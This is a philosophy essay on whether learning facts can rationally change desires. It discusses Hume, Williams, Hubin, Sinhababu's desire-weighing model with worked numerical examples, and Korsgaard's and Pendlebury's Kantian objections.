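# Whether Learning Facts Can Rationally Change What We Want

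## Wanting, learning, and four ways a fact can change a want

People often stop wanting something when they learn more about it, and sometimes they start. Some philosophers think a fact can itself be a good reason to want a thing or to stop wanting it, while others think facts only redirect the wants a person already has. The second view descends from David Hume, the eighteenth-century Scottish philosopher who called reason "the slave of the passions". The dispute matters beyond the theory of action because several accounts of a person's good define it by what that person would want if better informed.

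Bernard Williams gives a much-discussed example in *Internal and external reasons* (1981). A man wants a gin and tonic and believes the bottle in front of him contains gin, but it contains petrol. Williams says the man thinks he has a reason to mix the petrol with tonic and drink it, but has none. If he drinks it, his desire and false belief still explain why, and he acts rationally relative to that belief. In Williams's example, the man doesn't learn of his mistake. If someone told him what was in the bottle, he would immediately stop wanting to drink it, but he would still want gin and would look for another bottle.

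So the man had the two desires Williams names, to drink what is in this bottle and to drink gin. The first is a derived desire, which a person has because they believe its object will bring about, or be a case of, something else they want. An intrinsic desire is a desire for something for its own sake. The desire for gin may itself be derived, if the man wants gin for the taste or to steady his nerves, but presumably the chain ends in an intrinsic desire.

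The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009) divides derived desires into instrumental and realizer desires. Wanting to save money in order to travel is instrumental. Wanting to drink what is in the bottle is a realizer desire, because if the man were right about its contents, drinking it would itself be drinking gin, rather than a means to it. A desire can also be both intrinsic and derived. A father may want his child to do well for the child's sake and also because he would otherwise lose sleep. A pill that guaranteed his sleep would remove only the second reason.

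In *Irrational Desires*, Donald Hubin (1991) holds that whether a desire is derived depends on its present relation to the person's other desires and beliefs. He imagines a woman who has so often turned on a tap and enjoyed a cool drink that she now wants to turn on taps for its own sake. Her desire grew out of another desire but no longer depends on it, so sorting desires by their origin would wrongly count hers as derived. A thirsty person who learns that the water is off should lose the wish to turn the tap, but there is no reason to expect the same fact to change the woman's desire.

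### Hume's argument

In *Of the influencing motives of the will*, a section of Book 2 of *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739), Hume argues that reason alone never moves anyone to act and can never oppose a passion, his word for desires, aversions and emotions alike. Part of his case is that reasoning about causes and effects leaves us indifferent unless we already care about one of them. The other part is an argument about representation.

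A thing can contradict the truth only if it represents something and gets it wrong. Hume describes this as a disagreement between ideas, taken as copies, and the objects they copy. But a passion is an "original existence" that copies nothing. When he is angry, he says, he no more refers to another object than when he is thirsty, or sick, or over five feet tall. So a passion cannot contradict truth or reason. In Book 3, Hume extends the argument to volitions and actions, which he calls "original facts and realities", and adds that if a desire cannot be contrary to reason, it cannot conform to reason either.

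Hume allows that a passion can be called unreasonable when someone fears or hopes for a thing that does not exist, or chooses means that will not achieve their end. In both cases, he insists, the fault strictly lies in the judgement, not the passion. A passion that involves no such mistake is neither reasonable nor unreasonable. In Hume's notorious example, it is not contrary to reason for a man to prefer the destruction of the whole world to the scratching of his own finger.

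Some commentators have treated lines like that one as exaggeration and looked elsewhere in the *Treatise* for a softer doctrine. Adrian Piper (1988), in *Hume on Rational Final Ends*, works through the relevant texts and concludes that Hume means exactly what he says. She counts this against him because a person whose final aim is to count blades of grass, or to spend every evening howling at the moon, seems to her plainly irrational, and Hume's account cannot explain why.

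Hume's premise that passions refer to nothing looks too strong as he states it. Anger is normally anger at someone, about something, and a desire is a desire for something. On most current theories, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the object of a desire is a conceivable state of affairs, such as drinking some tea soon. A modern Humean can give up the premise and appeal instead to what philosophers call direction of fit. When the world doesn't match a belief, the belief is false, like a mistaken statement, but when the world doesn't match a desire, the desire is merely unfulfilled, like a command that hasn't been carried out. This preserves the claim that desires are not true or false.

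Hubin's better objection is to Hume's step from the claim that wants cannot be false to the conclusion that they cannot be irrational. Hume seems to assume that only beliefs can be rational or irrational, but actions can be too. Hume might reply that an action is irrational only when it rests on an irrational belief. Hubin answers with the example of a gambler who knows that the events in a series are independent of one another and cares only about winning, but still bets in a way that would pay only if the events were dependent. The betting is irrational even though none of the gambler's beliefs is at fault. So something can be contrary to reason without representing anything.

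Hubin still accepts Hume's conclusion, and he is entitled to. The gambler's fault is failing to serve an end the gambler already has, so it is not an example of an end that is irrational apart from its effects on other ends. Hume has not shown that facts cannot count against an intrinsic desire, but his critics need more than the gap in his argument to show that facts can.

People who know only Hume's slogan that reason is the slave of the passions tend to miss another passage. Once we see that a supposition is false, or that some means will not work, he writes, "our passions yield to our reason without any opposition". He may long for a fruit because he thinks it tastes excellent, but the longing stops if he is convinced that he is wrong. He may also want to do something as a means to a good he desires, but that want is "only secondary", and he becomes indifferent to the action when he finds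 that it will not produce the good.

"Without any opposition" is worth taking literally. In the petrol case, the man surely also wants not to be poisoned, but that desire is not needed to end his wish to drink. If the bottle held plain water, he would not mind drinking it, yet his particular wish for what is in the glass would still end when he learned the truth, because it depended on a belief he no longer holds. So even on the view that desire has final authority, a change of mind need not involve one desire overpowering another.

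### Four kinds of change

The examples of the fruit and the bottle illustrate only one way a fact can change a want. We should distinguish at least four, because arguments about whether "facts change desires" often shift from one to another.

The simplest way a fact can change a want is by creating or removing a derived desire. Suppose a woman wants to catch the 7.40 train because it gets her to work. If she hears that the office is shut, she no longer wants to catch it. If she hears instead that the train is cancelled and a coach is leaving from the car park, she wants a seat on the coach. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes such desires as relatively unmysterious: a person already wants some end, comes to think that a thing would promote it or be an instance of it, and so wants the thing, more strongly the more they want the end and the more useful the thing seems.

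Humeans accept that these changes are rational, and they criticise people who fail to make them. Hubin's example is a naive investor who wants to buy shares in Megamotors, and whose only aim is to make money. The shares are about to crash. Her wish to buy them depends entirely on her wish to make money, and buying them will not make her any. Once she learns this, she ought to lose the wish to buy them because she still wants to make money.

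A fact can also activate a standing desire, which is a desire a person has even while not feeling it or acting on it. Suppose someone has wanted for years to see an old friend but rarely thinks about it. When a colleague mentions that the friend is in town this week, the person suddenly feels the wish vividly and reaches for the phone. They need not have gained a new intrinsic desire, because they already wanted to see the friend. Hume's account allows for this too. Piper quotes a passage from Book 3 in which he says that reason can excite a passion by informing us of the existence of "something which is a proper ...".

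The boundary of this category is slightly unclear. Some philosophers think that only desires now playing a part in a person's mind are real desires, and that a standing desire is just a disposition to produce them. On their view, the news about the friend did create a desire. The encyclopedia entry reasonably replies that a standing desire to try new teas explains why an unfamiliar tin on a kitchen counter catches someone's eye and pleases her, and that it is natural to call whatever explains this a desire. The choice of word matters little for the question of rational change, because on either view something already dormant in the person accounts for what they now feel.

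In merely causal change, a fact or event changes a desire without giving any reason for the change. Hubin gives two examples. Someone who wants tripe for dinner loses their appetite for it after hearing in detail where tripe comes from. Similarly, a person who wants to spend their life with someone might stop wanting to after learning every thought their partner has ever had. Both changes may be due to squeamishness or insecurity, and Hubin sees no reason to conclude that eating the tripe or staying with the partner was a bad idea.

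Merely causal change can create desires as well as destroy them, and with very little learning in the ordinary sense. A baby whose mother's presence regularly comes just before a full stomach and a dry bottom may come to want her presence for its own sake, through association alone. Something similar can happen to adults. In a Henry James story that Williams discusses, Owen Wingrave's family press him to join the army because his ancestors were all soldiers, but he hates everything about military life. Williams remarks that the family's moving rhetoric might give Owen both the wish to enlist and the belief that he has reason to, but that this wouldn't show he had the reason all along. To show that, one would need Owen to have come to the wish by thinking about the matter correctly.

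The remaining case is the rational revision of an intrinsic desire. Suppose a man spends his Sundays digging for wartime relics on a hillside. He does not sell them, and the digging serves no further purpose; he just wants to do it. He then learns that soldiers are still buried there and that their families find the digging deeply distressing. He might still want to dig but refrain for the families' sake, in which case a stronger desire has outweighed his desire to dig without changing it. Or he might no longer want to dig there. It has stopped seeming worth doing, and when asked why, he cites the families' distress. If that distress is the true explanation, and if it does count against wanting to dig, then he has revised an intrinsic desire in response to a reason.

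Both of those conditions are contested, and this is the only one of the four changes whose existence is seriously disputed. On the rationalist side, Derek Parfit's *Rationality and Reasons* (2001) asks what we have most reason to want and what we have most reason to do, and holds that the facts provide the reasons. Hubin holds that an intrinsic desire that could possibly be satisfied is never irrational in a way that stops it from giving its owner reason to act, unless the objection is to its effects. Uku Tooming's *Desire's Own Reasons* (2022) looks for reasons that bear on intrinsic desires, and sets instrumental ones aside because the norms of instrumental rationality plausibly cover them.

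Part of the dispute concerns what desires are. If wanting something were believing that one has reason to pursue it, evidence would bear on wants as directly as it bears on any belief. Alex Gregory defends a theory of this kind. Its main rival likens a desire to a perception in which something appears valuable. Gregory argues that his theory better explains how desires respond to evidence, and Kael McCormack (2023) challenges that argument in *Desire-as-belief and evidence sensitivity*.

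Another difficulty is that Humeans can nearly always redescribe the example. Perhaps the man on the hillside only ever wanted a harmless pastime, so his desire to dig there was derived and lapsed like the wish for the 7.40 train. Or perhaps he had a standing desire to be decent, and the news activated it. Introspection will not settle which description is right. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises the same problem for a proposal by the philosopher Michael Smith, who thinks that believing one would want something if one were rational tends to produce an intrinsic desire for it. Such reflection does seem able to produce a new desire, but it is hard to tell by introspection whether that desire is intrinsic or only a way of satisfying an older desire to be rational or moral.

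### Reasons that are also causes

A change of desire can have both a cause and a reason, so finding the cause does not disprove the reason. People who believe in rational revision sometimes say that the fact works on the desire by "something other than causal influence", which can wrongly suggest that the change must have only one or the other.

In the mid-twentieth century many philosophers did think about actions this way. According to *Reasons, actions, and the will*, a history of the debate, they were convinced that reasons could not be causes of anything, so that even "Gilbert knelt because he had decided to propose to Gertrude" did not cite the decision as a cause of the kneeling. Donald Davidson's article "Actions, Reasons and Causes" (1963) did most to overturn that consensus. His central point was that a person can have a reason to do something and do it, but not for that reason.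 Someone who poisons Charles may want both to spare him pain and to have him out of the way. Either motive would make sense of the poisoning. To say which of them was the reason it happened, we need a "because", and Davidson argued that the best account of this "because" is causal.

Davidson was writing about actions, but his point also applies to changes of desire. The man on the hillside learns about the families, and this sets off a process in his brain that ends with him losing interest in digging. Both sides can accept this. The rationalist claims only that what he learned can also be a reason for the change, when the change happens because of what the fact counts for or against. Davidson later described mental causes that are not reasons for what they cause. For example, if a young man believes he has shapely calves only because he would like to have them, his wish causes the belief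 but does not support it.

Suppose a second man has the same hobby as the digger, but loses his interest in relics as a side effect of a pill he takes for some ailment. By the following Sunday neither man wants to go up the hill, and we might not be able to tell them apart by their behaviour. But the digger can say what is wrong with digging there, while the second man can only say what happened to him. If it turns out that no soldiers are buried on the hillside and the families never minded, the digger has given up his hobby by mistake and has reason to reconsider. The second man's loss of interest didn't depend on a belief that could be mistaken. A friend who shared the hobby could also object that the digger was making too much of what he learned, but the second man did no reasoning that the friend could object to.

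Being able to correct the change in this way is a useful sign, but it does not prove the rationalist's case. The person who went off tripe was also responding to a belief, and might regain the appetite on hearing that the dish was mushrooms. The two cases are supposed to differ because the families' distress counts against wanting to dig, while the origin of tripe does not count against wanting to eat it, at least for someone who merely finds it disgusting. A vegetarian may disagree about the tripe. A Humean will ask what "counts against" could mean here, if not that digging would frustrate something else the man wants.

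It is also not enough for the fact to count against the desire and cause it to end. Suppose the news about the families upsets the digger so much that he falls ill, and because of the illness he no longer wants to do anything outdoors, including dig. The fact may be as good a reason as ever to stop wanting to dig, and it has caused him to stop. But its bearing on whether digging is worth wanting does not explain the change, which also ended his wish to go fishing.

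## Practical reasoning as a contest between existing desires

Hume thought that learning the truth can end a want "without any opposition", but everyday deliberation often involves conflict between desires, because people want more than they can have. Many philosophers in his tradition treat practical reasoning as a way of settling these conflicts. On the weighing model, a person's existing desires motivate different acts, and the person does the act with the most total motivation behind it. Learning a fact can change which act a desire motivates, or how strongly, but it leaves the person's intrinsic desires unchanged.

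Neil Sinhababu (2011), in *The Humean Theory of Practical Irrationality*, gives a version precise enough to calculate with. Each desire has a strength. It moves a person towards an act with a force equal to that strength multiplied by the difference the person thinks the act would make to the probability of satisfying the desire. If *s* is the strength of a desire and *Δp* is that difference, the total for an act is

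*s*₁*Δp*₁ + *s*₂*Δp*₂ + *s*₃*Δp*₃ + …

with one term for each desire the act bears on, and a negative term wherever the act makes satisfaction less likely. The person does the act with the highest total.

The probabilities are needed because people often act on long shots. Sinhababu's example is paying $1 for a 1 per cent chance of $500. The buyer doesn't believe she will win, so a theory based only on what would satisfy her if her beliefs were true might not count the purchase as rational, even though the ticket is worth $5 on average. *Δp* also needs to be a difference. Someone who lives next door to a concert hall and can hear everything from bed may badly want to hear tonight's band, but that desire gives them little motivation to buy a ticket, because they will probably hear the band anyway.

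Suppose a woman wants to hear a band and also wants to help a friend move house on the same evening. Her desire to hear the band has strength 6, but the concert may have sold out, so she thinks she has only a 0.5 chance of getting in. Her desire to help has strength 4, and she is 0.9 sure that she would be useful. She has no chance of doing either unless she tries. Her desire to hear the band therefore has a motivational force of 6 × 0.5 = 3.0, and her desire to help has a force of 4 × 0.9 = 3.6, so she goes to help her friend.

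On the way, she hears that tickets are still available at the door. This raises her probability of getting in to 0.8 and the concert's total to 4.8, so she turns round. Any news that raised the probability above 0.6 would have had the same effect. She likes the band and cares about her friend exactly as much as before.

The units are arbitrary, since doubling every strength would leave her choice the same, but the claim that the two desires can be compared on a single scale is substantive. Nobody can observe a strength of 6 directly, so a Humean has to infer the strengths from what people do, feel and say in many different situations.

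Expected utility theory, the standard theory of choice under uncertainty, has the same structure. It assigns each possible outcome a utility, a number representing how much the agent prefers it, and values an option by multiplying the utility of each outcome by its probability and adding the results. If a wasted evening has utility 0, the woman's first calculation for the concert is (0.5 × 6) + (0.5 × 0) = 3.0. When she learns something, she replaces her old probability for each outcome with its probability given what she has learned. This rule applies only to probabilities, so the utilities stay fixed.

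*Desire Beyond Belief* describes the philosopher Richard Jeffrey's version of decision theory, in which two functions represent a rational agent's state of mind at any time. One gives her subjective probabilities and the other gives the values she places on things. Learning more can change the value of an option, because that value is an average over the ways the option might turn out. Going to the concert hall, for example, was worth 3.0 to her before the news and 4.8 after it. The theory therefore allows derived desires to strengthen or weaken as she learns facts. Ordinary learning cannot change the utilities of fully specified outcomes, though decision theorists have also built models in which those utilities change.

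### Regret and temptation

The weighing model gives a natural account of mixed feelings. When the woman turns back towards the concert, her desire to help her friend has been outweighed, but it still pulls with the same force of 3.6. This would explain why she hesitates and sends an apologetic message, and why she might turn round again if she heard that her friend had hurt his back. In his *Reply to Symposiasts*, Sinhababu (2018) adds that a desire causes displeasure when a person thinks of failing to get what they want. So we should expect her to feel some regret during the concert even if she is sure she chose correctly.

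Temptation is harder to explain, and a simple weighing model seems to rule out one important kind. If people always do what they expect will best satisfy their desires, and doing so is rational, then they can act irrationally only when they are mistaken about the facts. The Kantian philosopher Christine Korsgaard raised this objection in the 1990s with the example of Howard, a man in his thirties who will not live past fifty unless he has a course of injections now. Howard understands this and admits that the extra years would be worth more than avoiding the needle, but he refuses the treatment because injections horrify him.

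Sinhababu answers by measuring desires in two ways. What a person does depends on the force of their desires at the moment of action, while what it is rational for them to do depends on the desires' standing strengths, which remain stable as images and opportunities come and go. A person's action can differ from the rational one because a vivid sight or mental picture of a thing amplifies the force of a desire for it or an aversion to it. Sinhababu takes this from Hume, who observed that the same good produces a violent passion when it is near and only a calm one when it is far away.

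Sinhababu doesn't put numbers on Howard's case, but suppose Howard's desire to live past fifty has a standing strength of 8 and his aversion to injections has a standing strength of 3. At home, he books the appointment. At the clinic, the sight of the needle triples the force of the aversion to 9, and he walks out. He has acted irrationally because his standing desires still favour the injections by 8 to 3.

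Inventing desires' standing strengths just to get the right verdict would be cheating, but there can be independent evidence for them. Sinhababu describes a smoker who is trying to quit. He would smoke if he were in a smoky bar, but we might still say, while he is asleep, that he wants to quit more than he wants to smoke. He tells people this, and it is why he stays out of smoky bars.

Korsgaard expected a reply of this sort and thought that it abandoned the Humean position. She argued that if Howard ought to follow what he "really wants" instead of what moves him most, there must be a rational requirement to do so that goes beyond taking the means to one's ends. Sinhababu sees no reason why a Humean cannot define rational action by standing desires, but admits that this definition undermines one traditional argument for the Humean theory. The argument is that having a reason requires being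 motivated, being motivated requires a desire, and so having a reason requires a desire. Someone who says that Howard's strongest motivation was not his best reason can no longer rely on the link between reasons and motivation. Sinhababu recommends defending the theory on the ground that it fits our intuitions about which actions are rational.

That seems a fair tradeoff, but it means the weighing model contributes less to the dispute about facts and desires. Even if the model correctly predicts what people do, there may be standards for judging them that don't come from their existing desires.

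### Where is the agent?

A more radical complaint is that the model describes a struggle inside a person but leaves the person nothing to do. Korsgaard (1999), in *Self-Constitution in the Ethics of Plato and Kant*, develops this complaint against the Combat Model of the soul, in which reason and passion are separate sources of motivation that fight for control. Hume denied that reason is a force at all, which removes the fight between reason and passion but still leaves the passions competing with one another. Korsgaard asks how an action differs from a blush or a spasm if it is only the outcome of forces at work in someone.

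Adding a person who chooses between reason and passion does not obviously help. We would need to know what this chooser is, if it is neither reason nor passion, and on what principle it chooses. If it compares the merits of the two sides, it has already sided with reason, because comparing merits is what reason does, and it is hard to see how it could ever choose passion.

Korsgaard prefers the Constitutional Model, which she finds in Plato's *Republic*. Plato compares the soul to a city with rulers, soldiers who carry out the rulers' orders, and a population of farmers, craftsmen and traders. In a deliberate action, appetite makes a proposal, reason decides whether to act on it, and spirit, the part of the soul responsible for anger and resolve, carries out the decision. The parts have different jobs, like the offices set up by a political constitution. A president who needs the agreement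 of congress to go to war and starts one without it has usurped the role of congress, rather than beaten it in a fair contest.

The Constitutional Model applies even when there is no conflict. Suppose a thirsty man drinks and has no objection to doing so. In Plato's description, his soul assents to the drink as though answering a question. Korsgaard takes this to mean that something in him has endorsed the proposal to drink, so he doesn't act directly from thirst. His action belongs to him as a whole person because it came about through the whole procedure.

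A Humean can reasonably ask on what basis reason decides. If it relies only on the person's other desires, the Constitutional Model begins to look much like the weighing model. Korsgaard answers that reason has principles of its own, which she traces to Plato's account of justice and Kant's categorical imperative, but Humeans dispute that there are such principles. We also learn less from her model than one might expect about whether facts can change desires. A thirsty man who learns that the water is bad for him may reject his appetite's proposal to drink it and remain just as thirsty.

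R. Jay Wallace makes a related criticism of what he calls the "hydraulic model", the view that our intentional actions follow from the relative strength of our desires. Hannah Altehenger's *Deliberative Agency, Self-Control, and the Divided Mind* (2021) explains his argument and tries to answer it. Wallace accepts that if the model were true, people could still think about what to do and reach a conclusion. The woman might judge that she has most reason to help her friend. But she will help only if her strongest desire happens to be to help, and on Wallace's account a desire is a state we simply find ourselves in. Acting on her judgement would then be what he calls a "fortuitous coincidence".

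Wallace thinks that the hydraulic model allows only one kind of self-control, in which we manipulate our own desires, for example by taking a cold shower, and hope that the right one turns out to be strongest. He also asks how a person starts doing this. If it starts with a thought that just occurs to them, they have not done anything. If they start it intentionally, then according to the model a desire must have caused them to, and they merely found themselves with that desire too. Wallace concludes that we need a capacity for choice that our desires do not constrain.

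Altehenger thinks a divided mind can explain how people begin to resist a craving that is, at that moment, their strongest desire. On this view, which comes from the philosopher Chandra Sripada, people have a deliberative system of motivation and an impulsive one, and only desires in the deliberative system can start an exercise of self-control. A sudden craving for a cigarette belongs to the impulsive system, so it cannot help or hinder the decision to look away from the packet or to think about lung disease.

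It is less clear that dividing the mind removes the element of luck. If deliberative desires reliably follow people's judgements about what they have most reason to do, the match between judgement and action is no coincidence, but judgement then affects desire in a way that the arithmetic of strengths and probabilities does not include. If deliberative desires don't follow judgement, it is again a matter of luck whether people want to control themselves when they think they should.

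### Desires in the background

These objections get some of their force from how deliberating feels. The woman on her way to her friend's flat is thinking about the band and the number of stairs, not comparing a 6 with a 4. In *Backgrounding Desire* (1990), Philip Pettit and Michael Smith argue that a desire can still be moving her. A desire is in the background of a decision when it helps motivate the person to make that decision. It is also in the foreground when the person thinks about the desire itself and treats the fact that an option would satisfy it as a justification for choosing that option. They hold that desires are always in the background but need not be in the foreground.

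People normally treat some desires, such as cravings, as facts about themselves. Someone irritated by a craving for a cigarette might be equally happy to smoke or to take a pill that removes the craving, because either would end the irritation. But someone who wants to visit their mother in hospital would not regard a pill that removed this desire as a substitute for going. They are thinking about their mother, and their desire shows up in what they notice about her situation and what they count as a reason to go.

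So the weighing model is compatible with the observation that people reason about the world rather than about their desires. But the rationalist can use this observation too. Suppose the visitor plans to go because she thinks her mother is lonely, then learns that her mother has company all day and would rather sleep. She no longer has what she took to be her reason for going. A Humean can say that the news made a visit less likely to satisfy some further desire, such as a desire that her mother be content. But she need not have consciously considered that desire in her reasoning, so the Humean needs some other ground for saying that she has it.

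At other times people do consider what they want. In *The Sources of Normativity* (1996), Korsgaard describes having a powerful impulse to act and then reflecting on it: "I back up and bring that impulse into view". The impulse no longer dominates her, and she has to ask whether it gives her a reason to act. T. A. Pendlebury's *The Kantian's Desire* (2025) discusses a criticism of this image by several otherwise sympathetic philosophers. They object that if I can stand back from my desires as though they were brute forces unconnected to my reason, it is mysterious why those desires should count at all when I decide what to do. These critics prefer to think of human desires as themselves expressions of reason, much like judgements that something is worth doing.

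Pendlebury argues that desires can originate outside reason and still be relevant to it, because reason can give them their role in deliberation. The argument draws on Kant, who held that every finite rational being necessarily has its own happiness as an end. Happiness here is roughly the satisfaction of one's inclinations as a system, given that they must be jointly achievable and fit into a whole life. Pendlebury calls it a "big end with little ends in it". Wanting something makes it a candidate for being one of the little ends, but does not guarantee that it becomes one. The moral law then restricts which candidates a good person will adopt.

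We have this end because we are needy animals who know that we have a future. Other animals also have needs, and their inclinations direct them towards what they need, but only a rational animal pursues particular things with an idea of its whole life. On this account there is no further puzzle about how desires enter into deliberation, because dealing with them is part of what human practical reason is for.

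This is a better defence of Kant than of Korsgaard, as Pendlebury recognises. Korsgaard thinks that freedom requires us to choose our ends, so she denies that the will has any necessary end and cannot use Kant's explanation as it stands. She might instead say that the will is partly a capacity to secure what is good for us, but Pendlebury finds no explicit statement of this in her work.

The disagreement affects whether learning a fact can rationally change a desire. If desires resemble judgements about what is worth doing, a fact that bears on the judgement should also bear on the desire. On Pendlebury's reading of Kant, inclinations are blind to reason, and a fact can rationally change only whether we adopt the object of an inclination as an end. The man who gave up digging for relics on the hillside might have dropped the plan for good reasons and still felt inclined to dig. Someone could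 be fully Kantian about action and still doubt that reasoning revises what we feel drawn to.

### Can a self made partly of desires deliberate?

In *Humean Nature* (2017), Sinhababu holds, contrary to Korsgaard, that people consist at least partly of all their desires. He also holds that no other state of mind motivates them. If he is right, what a person's desires do is part of what the person does, so it is a mistake to object that desires do everything and leave the agent nothing to do.

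Carla Bagnoli (2018), in *Reflective Efficacy*, replies that including desires in the self does not explain how a person can assess them. Her example is Al, who is on a spaceship and has a strong desire to use up all its energy at once. He knows that no more can be generated and that some must be saved for later days. To reason his way to restraint, he has to recognise a reason to wait that doesn't depend on how strong his desire is. On Sinhababu's theory, she argues, only the strength of Al's desires can settle whether he waits. There is no guarantee that the strongest desire is the correct one to act on, and Al has no standpoint from which to ask whether it is.

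Sinhababu responds that a desire can feel less intense than another and still be stronger. Al's concern for the future may feel calm because next week is hard to picture, yet it may outweigh a craving he feels much more keenly. Two weaker desires can also together outweigh a stronger one. For example, Al might want both to save energy for later and to do what is most important, whatever that turns out to be. In the concert example, a further desire to see someone else who is helping with the move, with strength 2 and probability 0.7, would add 1.4 to the friend's 3.6, and the total of 5.0 would exceed the concert's 4.8.

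Sinhababu also cites procrastination as evidence. People often pursue a vivid distraction while judging that something else matters more, as we should expect if judgements about importance cannot overcome a desire on their own. Someone who would leave energy for the others is also likely to feel bad on discovering that he left them none. Sinhababu takes this feeling as a sign that a desire motivated the restraint, since beliefs are not regularly connected with pleasure and displeasure in this way unless a desire is present.

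Procrastination counts against any theory on which judging something more important guarantees that one will do it, but Bagnoli's Kantians do not hold such a theory. She stresses that reasoning can fail to move people and that reflective agency is a rare accomplishment. The link with feeling bad also does not show whether the judgement or the desire came first. If Al's judgement had produced a new desire to save energy, he would feel just as bad about using it all.

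The two are mostly answering different questions, though. Sinhababu explains how Al could hold back, while Bagnoli asks what would make holding back the correct conclusion. Sinhababu's earlier paper does contain an answer to her question. If Al's standing desire to survive is stronger than his standing desire to use the energy, it is irrational for him to use it all tonight, however strong the craving has become. So even if Al's self is made of desires, he can make mistakes, and he can notice when he is about to make one.

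Al might instead calmly and consistently care more about being warm tonight than about being alive next week. If he has no false beliefs and vivid images have not distorted his thinking, he deliberates perfectly by the standard of his standing desires when he burns it all. Bagnoli's objection is strongest here, because Al could hardly ask whether his ranking is good if he could answer only by consulting that ranking. A committed Humean will accept this result, just as Hume accepted that preferring the destruction of the world to the scratching of his finger is not contrary to reason.

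### A desire that loses its ground

The same limitation affects ordinary changes of mind. If the woman on her way to the concert hears that it has been cancelled, the model can easily explain the effect. Her probability of hearing the band falls to zero, so the pull towards the hall disappears without any opposing desire. Her desire to hear the band still has a strength of 6, and she will look up the next date.

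Suppose she instead learns that the songs she was looking forward to make fun of the victims of a real crime, and that the victims' families have begged the band to stop playing them. She might still long to hear the songs but also want not to take part in hurting anyone. If the new desire has strength 3, and she would frustrate it by getting into the concert, it subtracts 3 × 0.8 = 2.4 from the concert's 4.8. The remaining 2.4 is less than the friend's 3.6, so her desire to hear the songs is outweighed and she goes to help with the move.

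Alternatively, she might no longer want to hear them at all, because she has stopped finding them funny. Philosophers call a desire "undercut" when it loses its ground like this. She still goes to her friend's, as in the first case, but she would act differently in the two cases if the friend rang to say that the move was off. In the first, she would go to the concert, because it still has a total of 2.4 and nothing competes with it. In the second, nothing would draw her to it any more.

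We can represent the second case by replacing the 6 with a 0, but the weighing model has no rule for making that change, because it starts from given strengths of intrinsic desires and calculates what follows. If a pill had destroyed her taste for music, we would write the same 0 and the calculation would be the same.

Sinhababu adds a rule about when reasoning can remove a desire. Reasoning creates a desire for a means by combining a desire for an end with the belief that the means would make the end more probable, and it removes a desire only by breaking up such a combination. The rule works well for the man with the bottle of petrol. But if the woman wanted to hear the songs for their own sake, there was no such combination to break up. A Humean who accepts the rule must either redescribe her desire as derived, as with the man on the hillside, or say that the news made her stop wanting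 to hear them, but not through reasoning. We cannot determine from the strengths and probabilities whether either account is true, or whether the rationalist is right that she saw a reason to stop wanting to hear them.

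## The Humean case that reasoning needs a desire to start from

A Humean who says that the concertgoer stopped wanting to hear the songs, but not through reasoning, is relying on the claim that people can change a desire by reasoning only if a desire is among the premises they reason from. Sinhababu (2009) calls this claim "Desire Out? Desire In!" and makes it one half of the theory in *The Humean Theory of Motivation Reformulated and Defended*. The other half is the Desire-Belief Theory of Action, according to which nobody acts without a desire, and the only other state of mind an action could require is a belief about how to get the thing desired.

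This second principle applies only to reasoning. Drugs, habits and associations can create or destroy desires without starting from an existing desire. The principle also covers changes in a desire's strength. In his doctoral dissertation, *A Treatise of Humean Nature*, Sinhababu (2008) does not call a view "Humean" if it allows reasoning from beliefs alone to make us want something more or less than before.

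### A stronger theory than Smith's

Many philosophers regard Michael Smith as the leading defender of the Humean theory, but his version, in *The Moral Problem* (1994), contains only something like the first principle. Smith holds that any reason that moves someone to act consists of a desire and a belief that the action would satisfy that desire. He does not restrict where the desire can come from.

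Smith wanted to reconcile the Humean theory with the claims that moral judgements are beliefs and that people who judge an act to be right are normally motivated to do it. These claims seem to conflict with the theory, because if beliefs cannot motivate without a desire, it is hard to see how merely judging an act to be right could motivate anyone. Smith's solution is that the judgement can produce the desire. He thinks we deliberate about our desires by trying to fit them into a more coherent and unified set. Someone who concludes that they would want something if they were fully rational may come to want it for that reason.

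The man who gave up digging for relics could have changed in this way. He thinks about the families' distress, concludes that he would not want to dig there if he were fully rational, and loses the desire. His actions before and after the change all still come from a desire and a belief. But his reasoning need not have started from a desire, because a belief about what he would want if he were fully rational is not a desire.

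Sinhababu (2018), in *Précis of Humean Nature*, accuses Smith of "betraying Hume to the Kantians", because if beliefs about reasons could create and destroy desires, reason would be the master of the passions. Whoever is more faithful to Hume, the dispute should be about whether beliefs can do this. Joshua May (2013), in *Because I Believe It's the Right Thing to Do*, defends the rationalist side but agrees that every intentional action requires a desire. He denies only that the explanation must always go back to an earlier desire. So we can accept all of Smith's version of the Humean theory and still think that learning facts can rationally change what people want for its own sake.

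Even the second principle, as Sinhababu worded it in 2009, leaves room for reasoning to change intrinsic desires. It requires only that the premises include some desire, so the digger might lose his intrinsic desire to dig by reasoning from a wish to be decent. Under Sinhababu's later rule, reasoning can only make or break combinations of desires with beliefs about means. An intrinsic desire is not such a combination, so the digger could not lose his in this way.

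Some Humeans think these are truths about any possible agent, but Sinhababu claims only that human psychology works this way. He wrote in 2018 that angels, if they exist, may be able to reason from beliefs alone to a new desire, but that many mammals, "including humans", cannot. Limiting the claim to humans barely weakens his argument with Smith, since theories of moral judgement are supposed to apply to human beings. But he has to defend the theory with evidence about how people think and feel.

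It also limits what the theory could show about reasons. In the dissertation, Sinhababu declines to add a condition discussed by Ralph Wedgwood, that all motivation ultimately comes from desires we are not rationally required to have. He does not want a theory of motivation to depend on which desires are rationally required. So both of his principles could be true even if everyone were rationally required to want other people not to suffer. A person who lacked that desire could not reason their way to it from beliefs alone.

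### What a desire does

The claim that every action needs a desire would be trivial if "desire" just meant whatever gets people to act. Sinhababu avoids this by describing several other effects of desires, so that we can look for evidence of a desire apart from the action it is supposed to explain. The most obvious effect of a desire is motivation, which grows with the strength of the desire and the person's confidence that acting will work.

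Desires also affect how we feel. We are pleased when we vividly imagine getting what we want or when it becomes more likely, and displeased when we imagine failing or when it becomes less likely. Sinhababu takes the feeling to be roughly proportional to the strength of the desire times the change in probability. Suppose two people apply for similar jobs, and each wants the job with strength 5. One thought her chances were 0.2 and the other 0.7, and both now hear that their chances are 0.8. The first should get a burst of pleasure of about 5 × 0.6 = 3.0, and the second only about 5 × 0.1 = 0.5, though their desires and current chances are the same.

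A desire also directs attention. A hungry person who walks into a kitchen will notice the coconut cream pie rather than the grain of the wooden table. Vivid images temporarily strengthen a desire's effects, as the sight of the needle strengthened Howard's aversion to injections.

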